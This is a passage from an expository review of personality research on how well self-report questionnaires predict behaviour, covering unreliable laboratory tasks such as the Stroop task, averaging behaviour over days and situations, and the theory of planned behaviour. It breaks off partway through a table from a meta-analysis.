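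Extraversion therefore seems to have an advantage mainly because so many studies record people talking to each other. The advantage disappears in economic games, where people share or keep money and talking hardly matters. In the meta-analysis by Uttl, White and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences*, conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 with laboratory tests of whether people remember to carry out a plan, though one might expect it to predict this well. Two studies of timed tasks in everyday life found higher correlations of 0.12 and 0.21.

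### Is 0.2 to 0.3 the right centre?

The average correlation between self-reports and observed behaviour depends on which correlations are included. When researchers choose a trait and a behaviour that are plainly related, the correlations are roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The correlation between extraversion and talking in daily life falls in that range, as does the average from Kolar and colleagues' laboratory study. Correlations for extraversion in filmed interactions are often somewhat higher, around 0.4.

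Across all pairs of traits and behaviours, the average size of the correlations was probably around 0.1 or less, much lower than the table's 0.16 for everyday behaviour. The 0.16 covers only the significant correlations, which were 163 of roughly 620. With 462 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.09 to be significant, so most of the others must have been smaller than that. Mischel's range now looks too high as a claim about traits and behaviour in general. Many of the pairs, such as extraversion and coughing, had no reason to be related, but Mischel did not limit his range to well-matched pairs.

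The correlations also vary widely. Those between traits and behaviour ran from about zero to 0.4 in these studies, and those for self-ratings of particular acts reached 0.55. Some of this variation is due to chance. If the true correlation had been 0.26 for all 20 behaviours that the 79 students rated, sampling error alone would have given the results a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with the actual 0.13. The correlations for television and one-on-one talking are too far from the average for chance to be a likely explanation, but the other 18 could all have come from the same true correlation. The study therefore doesn't show that people know more about how much they sing (0.34) than about how much they laugh (0.23).

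## How much of the gap comes from unreliable laboratory tasks?

The lowest correlations between self-report and behaviour come from laboratory tasks, even when psychologists use the questionnaire and the task to measure the same thing. Most of the evidence concerns self-control, the ability to hold back an impulse for a longer-term goal. On a self-control questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I am lazy". In the Stroop task, they see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as RED in green letters, and name the colour of the letters as fast as they can. Reading is such a strong habit that the word gets in the way, and psychologists treat the ability to ignore it as a form of self-control. The Stroop task is one of many executive function tasks, which test how well people control their attention and responses.

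*A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) pooled 282 samples with more than 33,000 participants, who had all completed at least two measures of self-control. The measures included executive tasks, delay tasks (choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later), self-reports, and observer ratings (descriptions of the person by a parent, teacher or other acquaintance). The table shows the average correlation between two different measures of the same kind.

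| | Executive tasks | Delay tasks | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Delay tasks | | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Self-reports | | | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Observer ratings | | | | 0.54 |

Self-reports correlated with executive tasks at an average of only 0.10. That average comes from nearly 4,000 people and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.12, so sampling error doesn't explain why it is low. Averages for particular tasks ranged from -0.02 for a gambling game to 0.18 for tasks whose rules change partway through.

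The tasks look like weaker measures than the questionnaires. Self-reports correlated at 0.48 with other people's reports about the same person, so the questionnaires cannot be mostly noise. Executive tasks correlated at only 0.15 with one another. *Do Behavioral Measures of Self-Control Assess Construct-Level Variance?* (2020) also reports mostly small, non-significant correlations between behavioural measures.

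The true figure for executive tasks may be even lower than 0.10. *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate* (Wennerhold and Friese, 2020) describes five studies by Saunders and colleagues with more than 2,600 people in total. Participants filled in the most widely used self-control questionnaire and did the Stroop task or a similar one, and the combined data showed no relationship between the two. Saunders and colleagues suspected publication bias had inflated the earlier average. But Duckworth and Kern had looked for this bias and found unpublished correlations were about as large as published ones.

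### Ten hours of tests

*Correlation Database of 60 Cross-Disciplinary Surveys and Cognitive Tasks Assessing Self-Regulation* (Mazza, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 522 people who all took the same 23 questionnaires and 37 tasks, whereas a meta-analysis has to combine samples that each took a few of the measures. Participants had a week to finish about ten hours of online testing and earned around $70. Scoring produced 66 questionnaire variables and 138 task variables, which make 9,108 questionnaire-task pairs. Ignoring sign, the correlations for these pairs averaged 0.049, and the largest was 0.271.

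An average of 0.049 is close to zero. With 522 people, pairs of unrelated measures would still show an average of about 0.035 by chance. But most of the 9,108 pairs combined measures that had little reason to be related, such as a questionnaire about eating and a test of spatial memory. The 0.049 therefore cannot be compared with the 0.10 as if both described measures of the same thing.

Better-matched questionnaires and tasks did not correlate much more strongly, though. One questionnaire includes the item "Do you generally do and say things without stopping to think?" The Tower of London is a puzzle that people can solve efficiently only if they plan their moves first. Scores on the questionnaire correlated at -0.023 with planning time and at 0.063 with the number of unnecessary moves.

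Self-reports and behavioural measures also correlate weakly for traits other than self-control. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) list meta-analyses and large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, in which the average correlations ranged from 0 to 0.20. These include a 2017 study of risk preference by Frey and colleagues and a 2019 meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld on cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what other people think or feel.

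### What unreliability does to a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much low reliability reduces a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Unreliable measures lower the correlation that researchers observe, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose that self-reported self-control and self-control in a task truly correlate at 0.50. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the task has one of 0.35, the square root of their product is 0.55. Multiplying the true correlation by this figure gives 0.27, the correlation a researcher would observe on average. Even if the questionnaire and the task measured exactly the same trait, the observed correlation would average only 0.55.

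Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true correlation. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the reliabilities. The estimate is always larger than the observed correlation unless the observed correlation is zero or both measures are perfectly reliable.

Unreliable measures also make real relationships harder to detect. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, calculate that a researcher with perfect measures needs 84 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, which many psychologists would call good, the researcher needs 239.

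### Why a dependable experiment can be a poor test

The Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. When many laboratories repeated a set of well-known experiments in a project called Many Labs 3, every attempt to reproduce the effect succeeded. Personality researchers can still call the task unreliable, because they call a measure reliable only if it puts people in the same order every time, whereas experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears every time.

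A person's Stroop score is usually their average response time when word and colour conflict, minus their average when the two match. Suppose two versions of the task both have an average score of 100 milliseconds. In version A, everyone is affected almost equally, and people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. In version B, the standard deviation is 40 milliseconds. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds in both versions.

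| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Spread of true costs | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Spread of measurement error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total spread of scores | 22 ms | 45 ms |
| Average cost divided by total spread | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An experimenter would prefer version A because its effect is about twice as large relative to the spread of scores, so the experiment needs fewer participants. A personality researcher would prefer version B because it is more reliable. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between people, which is 0.2 (100/500) for version A and 0.8 (1,600/2,000) for version B. Both versions have the same measurement error, but people differ so little on version A that a small error is enough to change their order.

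The reliability paradox arises because experimenters spent decades choosing and refining tasks that affect everyone in the same way, and personality researchers then borrowed those tasks to study how people differ.

Subtracting one response time from another adds to the problem. People who respond quickly when word and colour match also tend to respond quickly when the two conflict, so subtraction removes much of the stable difference between people but keeps the random error in both times. Hedge and colleagues saw this with the flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows around it. In one group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40. The measurement was still fairly precise, with a typical error of just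 15 milliseconds in a person's difference score.

The students completed each task and an impulsivity questionnaire twice, three weeks apart, doing hundreds of trials of each task each time. In the go/no-go task they pressed a key for three letters and held back for a fourth, and their score was the number of times they pressed for the fourth. In the stop-signal task they had to cancel a response when they heard a tone.

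| Measure | Retest reliability, first group | Retest reliability, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop cost in response time | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker cost in response time | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal reaction time | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Go/no-go errors | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire (five scales) | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.89 |

Each group had only about 50 students, so these figures are rough; the confidence interval for the reliability of the flanker cost in the first group ran from 0.12 to 0.61. A third group gave the clearest example of the paradox. When people look at a large letter made of small letters, they usually identify the large one faster. As a group, the students showed this effect at a similar strength in both sessions, yet its retest reliability was zero.

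### Is unreliability enough to explain the gap?

Hedge and colleagues found an average reliability of about 0.45 across all their tasks. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.60. A true correlation of 0.50, about the correlation between two self-control questionnaires, would then appear as 0.30. Duckworth and Kern's average correlation between executive tasks and questionnaires was 0.10, and the same correction raises it only to 0.17.

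For a true correlation of 0.50 to appear as 0.10, the tasks would need an average reliability of about 0.05. Some studies in the meta-analysis probably used far fewer trials than Hedge and colleagues did, which would make their tasks less reliable. But an average that low is hard to believe, so unreliability seems to account for a good part of the gap but not all of it.

Results from the go/no-go task support this conclusion. Its error scores were about as reliable as some of the questionnaire scales, but in the meta-analysis go/no-go tasks correlated with self-reports at only 0.11, about the same as the Stroop task (0.12) and the average for executive tasks (0.10). Correcting for unreliability would not raise the correlation that Saunders and colleagues found either, because the correction divides the observed correlation, and theirs was zero.

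Correcting for unreliability sometimes changes the conclusion. In Hedge and colleagues' data, stop-signal times and go/no-go errors correlated at 0.52 before correction and 0.90 after it, so the two tasks may measure nearly the same thing. But correction also strengthened a correlation that was the opposite of what a general ability for self-control would produce. Students who were slower to stop had slightly smaller flanker effects, and correction took that correlation from -0.14 to -0.31.

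Dang and colleagues accept that poor reliability is one cause of the weak correlations but argue that it cannot be the only one. Some tests of empathy and emotional intelligence are reliable and still correlate weakly with self-reports. They also cite the risk preference study and the Saunders study, in which correcting for unreliability did not help.

### Combining the tasks

Researchers can also deal with noisy tasks by combining them. A person's score on one task reflects a stable difference between people, but also error and whatever is peculiar to that task. If several scores reflect the same ability, a statistical model can extract what they share and remove most of the error. Psychologists call the result a factor score or a latent score.

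Other psychologists cite Enkavi and colleagues' 2019 analysis of the ten-hour battery's retest reliability, alongside Hedge and colleagues' work, as evidence that such tasks separate people poorly. The reply is that unreliable individual scores don't rule out stable differences between people on the tasks. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, reduced 129 task scores to five factors, such as how fast people process information and how cautiously they respond. When 150 of the participants repeated the whole battery within four months, the factor scores were highly reliable, and more so than the individual task scores.

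Both sides can be right, because one side describes single scores and the other describes combinations of scores. The combined scores are the better test of the link with self-report, and the link is still weak. Eisenberg and colleagues could not predict questionnaire scores from the tasks or task scores from the questionnaires. The correlations were so weak that they mapped self-control separately for tasks and questionnaires instead of making a single map. Their result does not independently confirm that of Mazza and colleagues, because both papers analyse the same 522 people.

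*Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* (Strobel, Wieder and colleagues, 2020) separated out the error in a different sample. The 217 participants answered questionnaires about self-control and about how much they enjoy thinking hard. They also repeatedly chose between two visual patterns, each of which led to a simple question about a number. One pattern nearly always led to the same kind of question, while the other kept switching between two kinds, which is more tiring. People tend to come to prefer the easier pattern, and the researchers counted how often each person chose it.

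Everyone did two versions of this task on two occasions about five weeks apart. This let Strobel and colleagues separate each person's lasting tendency from the effects of the day, the version and random error. Lasting tendencies accounted for a considerable part of both the questionnaire scores and the choices, but the tendencies in the two measures were not significantly related. The researchers had planned the sample to detect correlations of 0.20 or more, so they could easily have missed one of 0.10 but were unlikely to miss one of 0.50.

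### Best performance and typical performance

If stable differences on the tasks are largely unrelated to stable differences on the questionnaires, the two probably don't measure the same thing. A personality questionnaire measures typical performance, or how someone usually behaves. The instructions on the most widely used self-control scale tell people to describe how they "typically are". A laboratory task usually measures best performance, because the researcher tells people to be fast and accurate, the task lasts a few minutes, and there is nothing else to do in the room. Someone who checks their phone all day at work may still be able to ignore the word RED during a ten-minute laboratory task.

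In a 2007 study described by Wennerhold and Friese, Freudenthaler and Neubauer asked some people how they would best deal with emotional situations and others how they usually do. Most people knew what would work, but not all of them reported doing it. The answers about usual behaviour also varied more from person to person. This suggests a second reason for the reliability paradox, which is that people may differ less on a test of what they can do than in what they usually do.

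Dang and colleagues describe a case in which people high in narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) reported much less empathy than others did, but these traits were unrelated to scores on highly reliable tests of empathy. People with these traits appear able to understand others' feelings but less inclined to do so. The questionnaire and the test can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

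Self-ratings also cover a wider range of situations than laboratory tasks. A person who rates "I am lazy" has to sum up years of work, housework and exercise, while the Stroop task covers a single habit, reading, in an artificial situation. The rating also reflects how people see their own behaviour, which may be mistaken, whereas the task records response times directly. Finally, one session is a small sample of anyone's behaviour, though averaging over many occasions can reduce this problem.

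These explanations make sense, but the evidence for them is less complete than the evidence for unreliability. Wennerhold and Friese point out that best and typical performance are moderately correlated, so tasks and questionnaires should still correlate noticeably. Delay tasks are also hard to explain this way, because choosing between ten dollars now and thirty dollars in a month has no best performance, and people presumably choose what they prefer. If the main obstacle were that tasks measure people at their best, delay tasks should agree with self-reports much better than executive tasks do. In the meta-analysis they agreed only slightly better, at 0.15 against 0.10, and the difference was not quite significant. Strobel and colleagues' participants were also free to choose whichever pattern they liked.

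The narrowness of the tasks may therefore matter more than the pressure to do well. Waiting for money, avoiding tiring questions and ignoring a printed word are small parts of self-control, and someone could be good at one and bad at the others. This would also explain why executive tasks correlate so weakly with each other, although their low reliability contributes to that too.

### Do the questionnaires deserve to win?

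Questionnaires usually predict outcomes outside the laboratory better than tasks do. Eisenberg and colleagues found that questionnaires predicted outcomes such as drinking and mental health moderately well, while tasks mostly failed to predict them. But the participants reported those outcomes themselves, so the questionnaire correlations compared one self-report with another.

Some of the questions also overlapped with the outcomes. In the same data, Mazza and colleagues found that a sensation-seeking scale correlated at 0.51 with how often people had six or more drinks on one occasion. One option on that scale is "keeping the drinks full is the key to a good party". Similar overlap raises the correlations between questionnaires. Three of the impulsivity and sensation-seeking questionnaires include nearly the same question about whether the person would like to go water skiing, and some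 of their scales correlate at more than 0.80.

*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports a study of pupils in low-income French schools that included questionnaires filled in by their teachers. The teachers' questionnaires had the highest correlations with behaviour and school results, although other researchers had predicted that they would be the worst measure. The behavioural task did worse than the questionnaires. The pupils' self-image cannot explain the high correlations for the teachers' ratings, but a teacher who knows a pupil's marks may well rate the pupil accordingly.

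### Building better tasks

Researchers have begun to design tasks that distinguish between people more reliably. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with modified versions of the standard tasks, which pushed people to process the conflicting information rather than ignore it. A modified flanker task, and another that combined the Stroop task with a similar one, gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues had used 720 for each of their versions.

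Making a task more reliable raises the highest correlation it can show with a questionnaire. If the task's reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while the questionnaire's stays at 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 would be observed as 0.40 instead of 0.28. If the true correlation is 0.17, as the corrected average suggests, the observed correlation would rise only from about 0.10 to 0.14.

Changing what the task measures may help more. *Decomposing Self-Control* introduced a task in which people had to keep working despite temptation, distraction or unpleasantness. Total scores correlated at 0.19 with self-reported self-control, and most of that correlation seemed to come from the part with temptations. Scores on the Stroop task, an anagram task and a delay task did not correlate significantly with the same questionnaire. But with about 120 participants, the confidence interval for the new task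 runs from 0.01 to 0.36, so the true correlation may be no higher than the usual 0.10.

Making the setting more realistic has not been enough by itself to bring task results into line with self-reports. *Measuring neurodevelopment of inhibitory control in children using naturalistic virtual reality* compared a lifelike virtual-reality task with a standard computer task in both children and adults. Among the adults, neither task correlated significantly with self-reports or with the other task.

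Dang and colleagues recommend that researchers who study differences between people use only highly reliable measures, which in practice mostly means questionnaires. They suggest using less reliable tasks to track how one person changes from hour to hour. In a study they cite, people were more likely to snack in the hour after they had done worse than usual on a go/no-go task, although people who did worse overall did not snack more. The Stroop task may not suit even this purpose. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* reports that when people repeated both tasks in daily life, the reliability of changes within a person was moderate for go/no-go and poor for Stroop.

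## What happens when many acts are averaged?

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists were wrong to compare a questionnaire of many items with a single act on a single occasion. This was like judging an intelligence test by how well one of its questions predicts school marks. A pupil may misread the question or guess the answer, and such accidents cancel out only over many questions.

Epstein argued that one act is like one test item. How much someone talks today depends partly on how talkative they are, but also on a sore throat, a deadline or a friend who happens to call. His remedy was aggregation, or averaging behaviour over many occasions before correlating it with other measures.

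Epstein tested the idea in four studies, using people's own daily records, ratings by others and objective measures of behaviour. In one study, students recorded their emotions and behaviour every day for about a month. He averaged the odd-numbered days and the even-numbered days separately and correlated the two averages. Correlations between two single days were usually below 0.30, but many reached 0.80 or more when each average covered about two weeks. He also found that personality questionnaires predicted averaged behaviour much better than they predicted single acts.

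### How much averaging helps

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula behind these results in 1910. If any two acts correlate at r, then for an average of n acts:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the minutes people talk on any two days correlate at 0.20, the reliability of a ten-day average is (10 × 0.20) / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 2.0/2.8, or about 0.71. The average is more reliable than a single day because whatever is stable about a person affects all ten days, while influences that vary from day to day, such as sore throats and deadlines, largely cancel out.

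A more reliable record of behaviour also correlates more strongly with a questionnaire, by the same logic as the attenuation formula:

r with the average = r with one act × √(reliability of the average / reliability of one act)

If extraversion scores correlate at 0.25 with talking on one day, they should correlate with the ten-day average at 0.25 × √(0.71/0.20), or 0.47.

| Days averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the questionnaire |
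|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.56 |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first five days, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56 however many days are added. After many days, the average contains almost no error, but the correlation is still limited by error in the questionnaire and by lasting influences on talking other than extraversion, such as a job in a call centre.

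The formula assumes that every pair of days is equally alike, but this Monday resembles this Tuesday more than it resembles a day next August. We therefore learn less about a student from thirty consecutive days in exam season than from thirty days spread over a year.

### Sampling behaviour several times a day

Researchers can collect enough occasions by experience sampling, which means asking people several times a day what they are doing or feeling. William Fleeson used this method in 2001 to plot the distribution of each person's behaviour over a few weeks. Someone who was quiet on average still had plenty of talkative hours, and the differences within one person over time were at least as large as the differences between people. Yet people's averages were stable, correlating at about 0.80 to 0.90 from one week to the next for behaviours related to the Big Five.

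*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports even steadier averages. Over ten days, older adults' average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 between the two weeks. How much each person fluctuated was also fairly stable, at 0.67 to 0.82, so people seem to differ in how variable they are.

These correlations compare behaviour with behaviour. *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) tested whether questionnaires predict average behaviour by combining 15 experience-sampling studies, conducted over eight years, with more than 20,000 reports. Participants completed an ordinary trait questionnaire and then described their current behaviour several times a day. Trait scores correlated with average behaviour at 0.42 to 0.56, depending on the trait, and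 at nearly 0.60 in the most strictly selected studies.

Extraversion was at the bottom of that range. *Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion*, by Breil, Geukes and colleagues, gives its correlation in the meta-analysis as 0.18 with a single report and 0.42 with the average. The first figure is just below Mischel's range and the second is well above it, although the people and the questionnaire are the same.

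According to the formula, averaging can more than double a correlation in this way only if single reports correlate with each other at 0.18 or less. Other studies suggest that momentary behaviour is steadier than that. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, between 48% (extraversion) and 58% (agreeableness) of the variance in momentary reports came from differences between people. That share is also the expected correlation between two reports picked at random from each person. Averaging helps less when behaviour is steadier, and if reports correlate at 0.48, it can raise a correlation by at most 44%, for example from 0.30 to 0.43.

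Averaging does not guarantee a high correlation, as a small recent study shows. Leikas (2026), in *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, texted 74 people, mostly students at Finnish universities, four times a day from Monday to Thursday for three weeks. Participants rated how friendly, compassionate, unselfish and rude, and how responsible, productive and sloppy, they had been in the past hour. Trait conscientiousness correlated with average conscientious behaviour at 0.44, in line with the meta-analysis. The correlation for agreeableness was only 0.18 and was not statistically significant.

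With 74 people, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.61 for conscientiousness and from -0.05 to 0.39 for agreeableness. They overlap, so the study does not show that averaging works worse for agreeableness. The averages also include two weeks in which participants received a morning message prompting them to do something kind or something responsible, so the behaviour was not entirely natural.

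### Is this just one self-report predicting another?

Experience sampling relies on people's own descriptions, so a person's self-image and rating habits can affect both measures, as with any two questionnaires. Leikas raises a related worry that people may differ in how friendly their behaviour must be before they call it friendly.

Averaging makes this problem worse. Suppose that 10% of the variance in single reports comes from lasting differences in behaviour, 10% from lasting differences in how people use the scale, and 80% from momentary influences. In an average of very many reports, the momentary variance almost disappears. The average would be almost perfectly reliable, but half of its remaining variance would come from scale use rather than behaviour. High week-to-week correlations cannot rule this out, because a habit of choosing high numbers is also stable over time.

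Experience sampling relies on people's reports of their own behaviour, and sound recorders give some idea of how much that matters. Recorders also sample behaviour over several days, but extraversion correlated with recorded talking at only 0.20, less than half the 0.42 from experience sampling. The comparison is imperfect, since extraverted behaviour includes more than talking. Extraversion also usually has the highest correlation of the traits when somebody else records the behaviour, but it had the lowest in Fleeson and Gallagher's meta-analysis. Perhaps people notice things about their own conscientiousness or openness that observers miss, or perhaps self-image has more influence on reports of behaviour that is harder to see.

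There is also evidence that shared method is not the whole explanation. In the second of Breil and colleagues' studies, 124 participants in Germany and their interaction partners described the same social interactions. More extraverted participants behaved more sociably by both accounts. Partners who were old friends may have reported the participant's reputation rather than the last conversation, but the participant's own use of the scale cannot explain the link with partners' ratings. Leikas's low correlation for agreeableness also counts against a large shared bias, because both measures were self-reports and most people like to think of themselves as kind.

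The meta-analysis therefore gives good evidence that traits predict average behaviour better than they predict single acts. Its figures of 0.42 to 0.56 are probably too high for behaviour that somebody else records.

### Stable over time, inconsistent across situations

A student who takes careful notes in every lecture is stable over time. If she also returns her library books promptly and keeps her room tidy, she is consistent across situations. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* points out that stability and consistency can't be fully separated, because changing the situation takes time and no situation repeats exactly. Still, averaging over thirty lectures is very different from averaging over thirty kinds of situation.

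Mischel and Philip Peake argued against Epstein in 1982 that averages over many days may agree because people keep returning to the same places. A student with the same lectures, flatmates and part-time job every week could have a very steady average even if her behaviour depended mostly on her surroundings.

Mischel and Peake observed students at a college in the American Midwest over a semester. They asked undergraduates there which acts and settings showed conscientiousness or friendliness, to make sure that the behaviours meant something to the participants. They then recorded conscientious behaviour repeatedly in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and other places. Students behaved much the same way each time they were in a similar situation. But the results across different types of situation resembled Newcomb's, and a student could be more conscientious than most in one place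 and less so in another.

Trait psychologists can answer by averaging over situations as well as days. By the Spearman-Brown formula, Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 implies a reliability of 0.77 for an average over all 21 camp situations. So the boys could differ reliably in how extraverted they were at camp overall, even though how much a boy talked at table only weakly predicted whether he played alone.

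This answer supports the idea that people differ in their general level of a trait, and a broad questionnaire needs only that difference to predict something. It does not raise the 0.14. However many situations a researcher averages, a conscientious person is still not conscientious in all of them.

In the college study, students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their behaviour within similar situations was more stable. Someone who agrees that she is a careful worker may be thinking only of the places where she is always careful.

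### What the average leaves out

If a person's behaviour reflects only a general trait level plus random error, the ups and downs around that level should differ each time researchers measure them. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this in a study, published in 1994, at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Trained observers followed the children for many hours over several weeks and noted how each child behaved in different situations, including when peers teased them, when peers approached them in a friendly way and when adults warned them.

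Nearly everyone is more aggressive when provoked, so the researchers compared each child's aggression with that of the other children in the same situation. The children's ups and downs across situations recurred. One child might be exceptionally aggressive when peers came over to play but less aggressive than most when an adult told him off, while another child did the reverse. Mischel calls these "if ... then" patterns behavioural signatures.

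Mischel accepts that averages are useful for describing what people are like on the whole, but he objects that averaging treats the signature as noise. In a later analysis of the college data, signature stability was nearly 0.5 for students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious and trivial for the others.

It is less clear how much predictive power is lost by averaging. Children at a camp for aggression problems were probably a good group for finding strong patterns. The patterns seem weaker in everyday adult life, and Fournier's study found them far less stable than people's overall levels. Breil and colleagues found that extraverts were generally more sociable than introverts, and that the gap widened in pleasant situations that demanded little effort or duty. They describe these combined effects of person and situation as small but consistent, though two earlier experience-sampling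 studies had found no significant ones.

Leikas's prompts had a larger effect of this kind. In the ordinary week, the slope linking trait agreeableness to reported agreeable behaviour was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.55 after participants acted on the message asking them to do something kind. Agreeable people may differ from others mainly when something calls for kindness. If so, an average over mostly uneventful afternoons would hide much of the difference. The prompt may also have changed how people described themselves, since agreeable participants could have taken more pride in carrying it out.

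### Predicting the next act

Averaging raises the correlation without making the questionnaire any better at predicting a particular day. In the invented group, the minutes people talk in a day have a standard deviation of 60. If extraversion correlates at 0.25 with talking on one day, the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average on extraversion is that they talk 15 minutes more than the group's average. When talking is averaged over 30 days, the correlation rises to 0.53, but the best guess for that person's daily average is still 15 minutes above the group's.

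The guess stays the same because 30-day averages vary less than single days. Quiet and talkative days cancel out, so the averages have a standard deviation of only about 29 minutes, and 0.53 times 29 is about 15. The standard deviation around the guesses falls from 58 minutes for a single day to 24 for the average, but it remains 58 for any one of those 30 days.

Even someone who knew each person's long-run average exactly could not predict the next day very well. If days correlate at 0.20, the long-run average correlates with any one day at √0.20, or 0.45, and the prediction errors still have a standard deviation of 54 minutes. No measure of people's lasting level could correlate more strongly than that with a single day, and the questionnaire's 0.25 is more than half of this maximum.

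W. W. Norton's chapter argues that people who call someone friendly usually mean how that person acts over time, which is what matters in choosing a roommate or an employee. The higher correlation is the relevant one for those choices. A manager who wants to know whether a new employee will speak up at tomorrow's meeting has to use the lower one.

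## Does asking about a specific behaviour predict it better?

The manager could ask the new employee whether she intends to speak at tomorrow's meeting, rather than how extraverted she is. Her answer would be a poor guide to how much she talks at parties, but it concerns the one act the manager wants to predict.

Attitude researchers arrived at this idea after decades of disappointing results. In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then gave them many chances to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. Attitudes and cheating correlated at only 0.02. Corey's attitude scale was established and reliable, as Armitage and Christian point out, so a noisy questionnaire probably doesn't explain the low correlation. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with observed behaviour, and Wicker's 1969 review found correlations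 that were rarely above 0.30.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that the questions in such studies often did not match the behaviour. Every act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) give the example of enrolling (action) in an adult education course (target) at a nearby community college (context) the next time the college runs it (time). Under the compatibility principle, a question predicts a behaviour well if both specify the same four elements at the same level of detail. A favourable view of adult education specifies only the target, so it may have little to do with whether someone enrols at this college next term.

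Under the principle, a question should match the behaviour being measured, so it shouldn't always be narrow. If a researcher counts enrolments in any course, anywhere, over the next 12 months, a question about enrolling at the local college next term is too narrow. A question about behaviour can also be too broad. In one study of managers in an exercise programme, their stated intentions to exercise over the next 12 months correlated at only 0.21 with how often they did a particular prescribed exercise, such as climbing stairs or lifting weights, over five months.

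### One behaviour at three levels of breadth

To predict whether a woman will use the contraceptive pill, a researcher can ask what she thinks of birth control, of the Pill, or of taking the Pill herself. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women in an American city for two years and found that prediction improved significantly as the question more closely matched the behaviour. Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that general attitudes to birth control were unrelated to use of the Pill, while attitudes to the Pill and to taking it were both correlated with use. This makes sense because a woman can strongly approve of birth control but use another method or want a baby this year.

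Even when the question matched the behaviour, the women's answers predicted it less well over two years than over one, and less well if their attitudes had changed in the first year. The answers also predicted less well when the outcome depended on events outside the woman's control. The study covered having a child as well as taking the Pill, and a couple who want a child may not conceive.

The best test of the principle comes from studies that varied how closely the attitude matched the behaviour and kept everything else the same. Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of eight such studies found that attitudes to performing the behaviour correlated with it at 0.54 on average, while general attitudes correlated at 0.13. Jason Siegel and colleagues later found the same pattern when they offered people a chance to register as organ donors. Claremont Graduate University (2014) reports that people who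 felt positive about registering were much more likely to do so than people who strongly supported organ donation in general. Attitudes to registering explained at least 70% more of the variance in registration than general attitudes did, so their correlation with it was at least 30% higher.

The contrast between 0.54 and 0.13 is convincing because both correlations come from the same studies. The 0.54 may be too high, though. Larger collections of studies find somewhat lower correlations between people's stated intentions and their behaviour, and intentions should be closer to behaviour than attitudes are.

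### The theory of planned behaviour

An intention is a stated plan to perform a specific act in a specific setting and time. Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour treats it as the last step before action and names three influences on it. The new employee is more likely to intend to speak at the meeting if she thinks speaking would do some good (her attitude to the behaviour), if she believes her colleagues expect it (the social norm), and if she feels able to do it (perceived control). Perceived control also predicts behaviour separately from intention, because an employee who doubts she will get a chance to speak is often right. This link should be weaker if she is wrong about how much control she has.

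The theory's questions are all about the act itself, so they are compatible with the behaviour they are used to predict. Most of the research is about health and other everyday behaviour, but *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the questions for language models.

*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) combined 185 tests of the theory published up to the end of 1997. Only 63 of them measured behaviour after the questionnaire, and the others used intention as the outcome.

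| Relationship | Number of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 115 | 0.49 |
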